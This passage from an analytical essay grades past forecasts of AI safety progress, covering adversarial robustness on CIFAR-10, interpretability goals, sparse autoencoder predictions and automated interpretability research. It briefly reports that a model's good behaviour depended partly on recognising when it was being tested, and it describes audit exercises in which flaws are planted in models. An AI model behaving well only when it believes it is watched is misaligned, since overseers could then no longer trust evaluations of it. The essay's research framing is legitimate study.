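Human performance is better evidence for a ceiling. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model had labelled wrongly. If people would have labelled all the others correctly, average human accuracy on all 10,000 is 90.46%. The team judged that the attack had destroyed the basis for the original label in 727 of the pictures, sometimes by turning the picture into a clear image of something else, so a classifier that interprets pictures as people do will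 get those wrong.

The close match between 90.46% and the fitted ceiling is partly luck. The human figure comes from three people who all worked on the study, and the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures is generous to them. The attack also targeted the classifier rather than the people, so an attack aimed at human vision might lower their score further. The exercise still shows that 100% is the wrong threshold for this test, and that 95% probably is too.

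When the team removed the 727 spoiled pictures, the same model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The model had not changed, but the gain of nearly 6 points equals almost three years of progress at the 2020 to 2024 average of about 2 points a year. The leaderboard still uses the original pictures, and its record still dates from 2024, so nobody has come close enough to the predicted ceiling to test it.

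### Amodei's goal for 2027

Forecasts about interpretability are harder to grade because they rarely specify a metric. In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

He based his optimism on recent results, especially the tracing of circuits and an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams, some using interpretability tools, tried to find it. He didn't fit a curve to any score, but in the same essay he bet that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). The 2027 date is therefore better read as a target for a larger effort than as an extrapolation.

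In late 2026 the goal isn't clearly overdue, since "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations to show that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, which is the kind of problem Amodei had in mind. But their attribution graphs had given satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts in 2025, and AISI concluded in May 2026 that such methods weren't mature enough to make up for a loss of readable reasoning. The goal looks unlikely to be met on time, though nobody appears to have published a detection rate that would show whether it has been met.

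Such a rate wouldn't be hard to define. A red team could plant one known problem in each of 20 models and count how many the investigators find. The investigators would have to find at least 15 for the 95% confidence interval for the true rate to be entirely above one half. Even then, planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

### Casper's predictions about one paper

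In early May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve. He gave probabilities of 80% to 99% to three modest results, such as dictionary items that look meaningful on inspection. He gave 5% to 25% to seven more demanding results, such as removing a harmful behaviour as well as ordinary fine-tuning can.

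The paper appeared later that month. By Casper's own grading, it achieved all three of the modest results and none of the demanding ones. He scored it by adding up the differences between what happened (1 or 0) and the probability he had given:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(o_i - p_i) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. But if the ten outcomes were independent, this sum would have a standard deviation of about 1 by chance, so the shortfall is unremarkable. His predictions were good, since everything he thought likely happened and none of the other outcomes did. He also anticipated the later finding that autoencoders did poorly against simpler methods on practical tasks. But he graded the predictions himself, and they concern the contents of one paper that was weeks away, so they don't show whether anyone can predict when a technique will reach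 a given score.

### When AI might take over interpretability research

A 2025 forecast instead extends a capability trend. It gives a 66% probability that AI will automate open-ended interpretability research between 2027 and 2030. It assumes that AI systems will need a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours for such work, and that horizons double every 100 to 250 days.

METR measured a time horizon of 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Reaching 40 hours from there would take 4.4 doublings, and reaching 1,000 hours would take 9.1. The most favourable combination of assumptions gives a date of mid-2026, and the least favourable gives mid-2031. Nobody can yet say whether the mid-2026 date was right, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on its 228-task suite.

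The forecast also assumes that a program can score whether an interpretability method has improved. AI agents have already done well where researchers had such a score. For example, they raised the performance gap recovered on chat preferences to 0.97. But inventing a new approach to interpretability is a much less well-defined task.

Even if AI systems take over interpretability research on the forecast date, they may not find a method that explains most of what a model does. The same forecast gives only a 5% chance that automated research would lead to a complete and readable account of a model before progress stalled for a year, and a 35% chance that it would account for a significant part of the model's performance. These probabilities are one person's judgements.

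### How much one scored forecast can support

Of these cases, only the CIFAR-10 forecast for June 2022 has a safety metric, a number, a date and a known outcome, and it was too optimistic. With only one such case, the 95% interval for the share of safety forecasts that are too optimistic runs from 2.5% to 100%. The case is a reason to take the possibility of slow progress seriously, but it doesn't justify adding a fixed delay to other forecasts.

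The series is more informative than the forecast. In the five years after 2019, the record rose by an average of 2.8 points a year, and the yearly gains had a standard deviation of 2.6. If future gains vary in the same way and are independent, the 95% interval for the total gain over the next five years runs from zero to more than the 26 points needed to reach 100%. This is the best long series there is, and most safety metrics have fewer readings, taken under less consistent conditions.

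Hypermind's forecasters also predicted robust accuracy for June 2023, 2024 and 2025, but in his 2023 follow-up Steinhardt graded only the forecasts for mathematics and exam questions. Anyone with the original distributions could easily score the other three forecasts against the leaderboard. The errors would be related, since all the forecasts come from the same contest and concern the same metric, but they would show whether the forecasters' errors grew as they looked further ahead.
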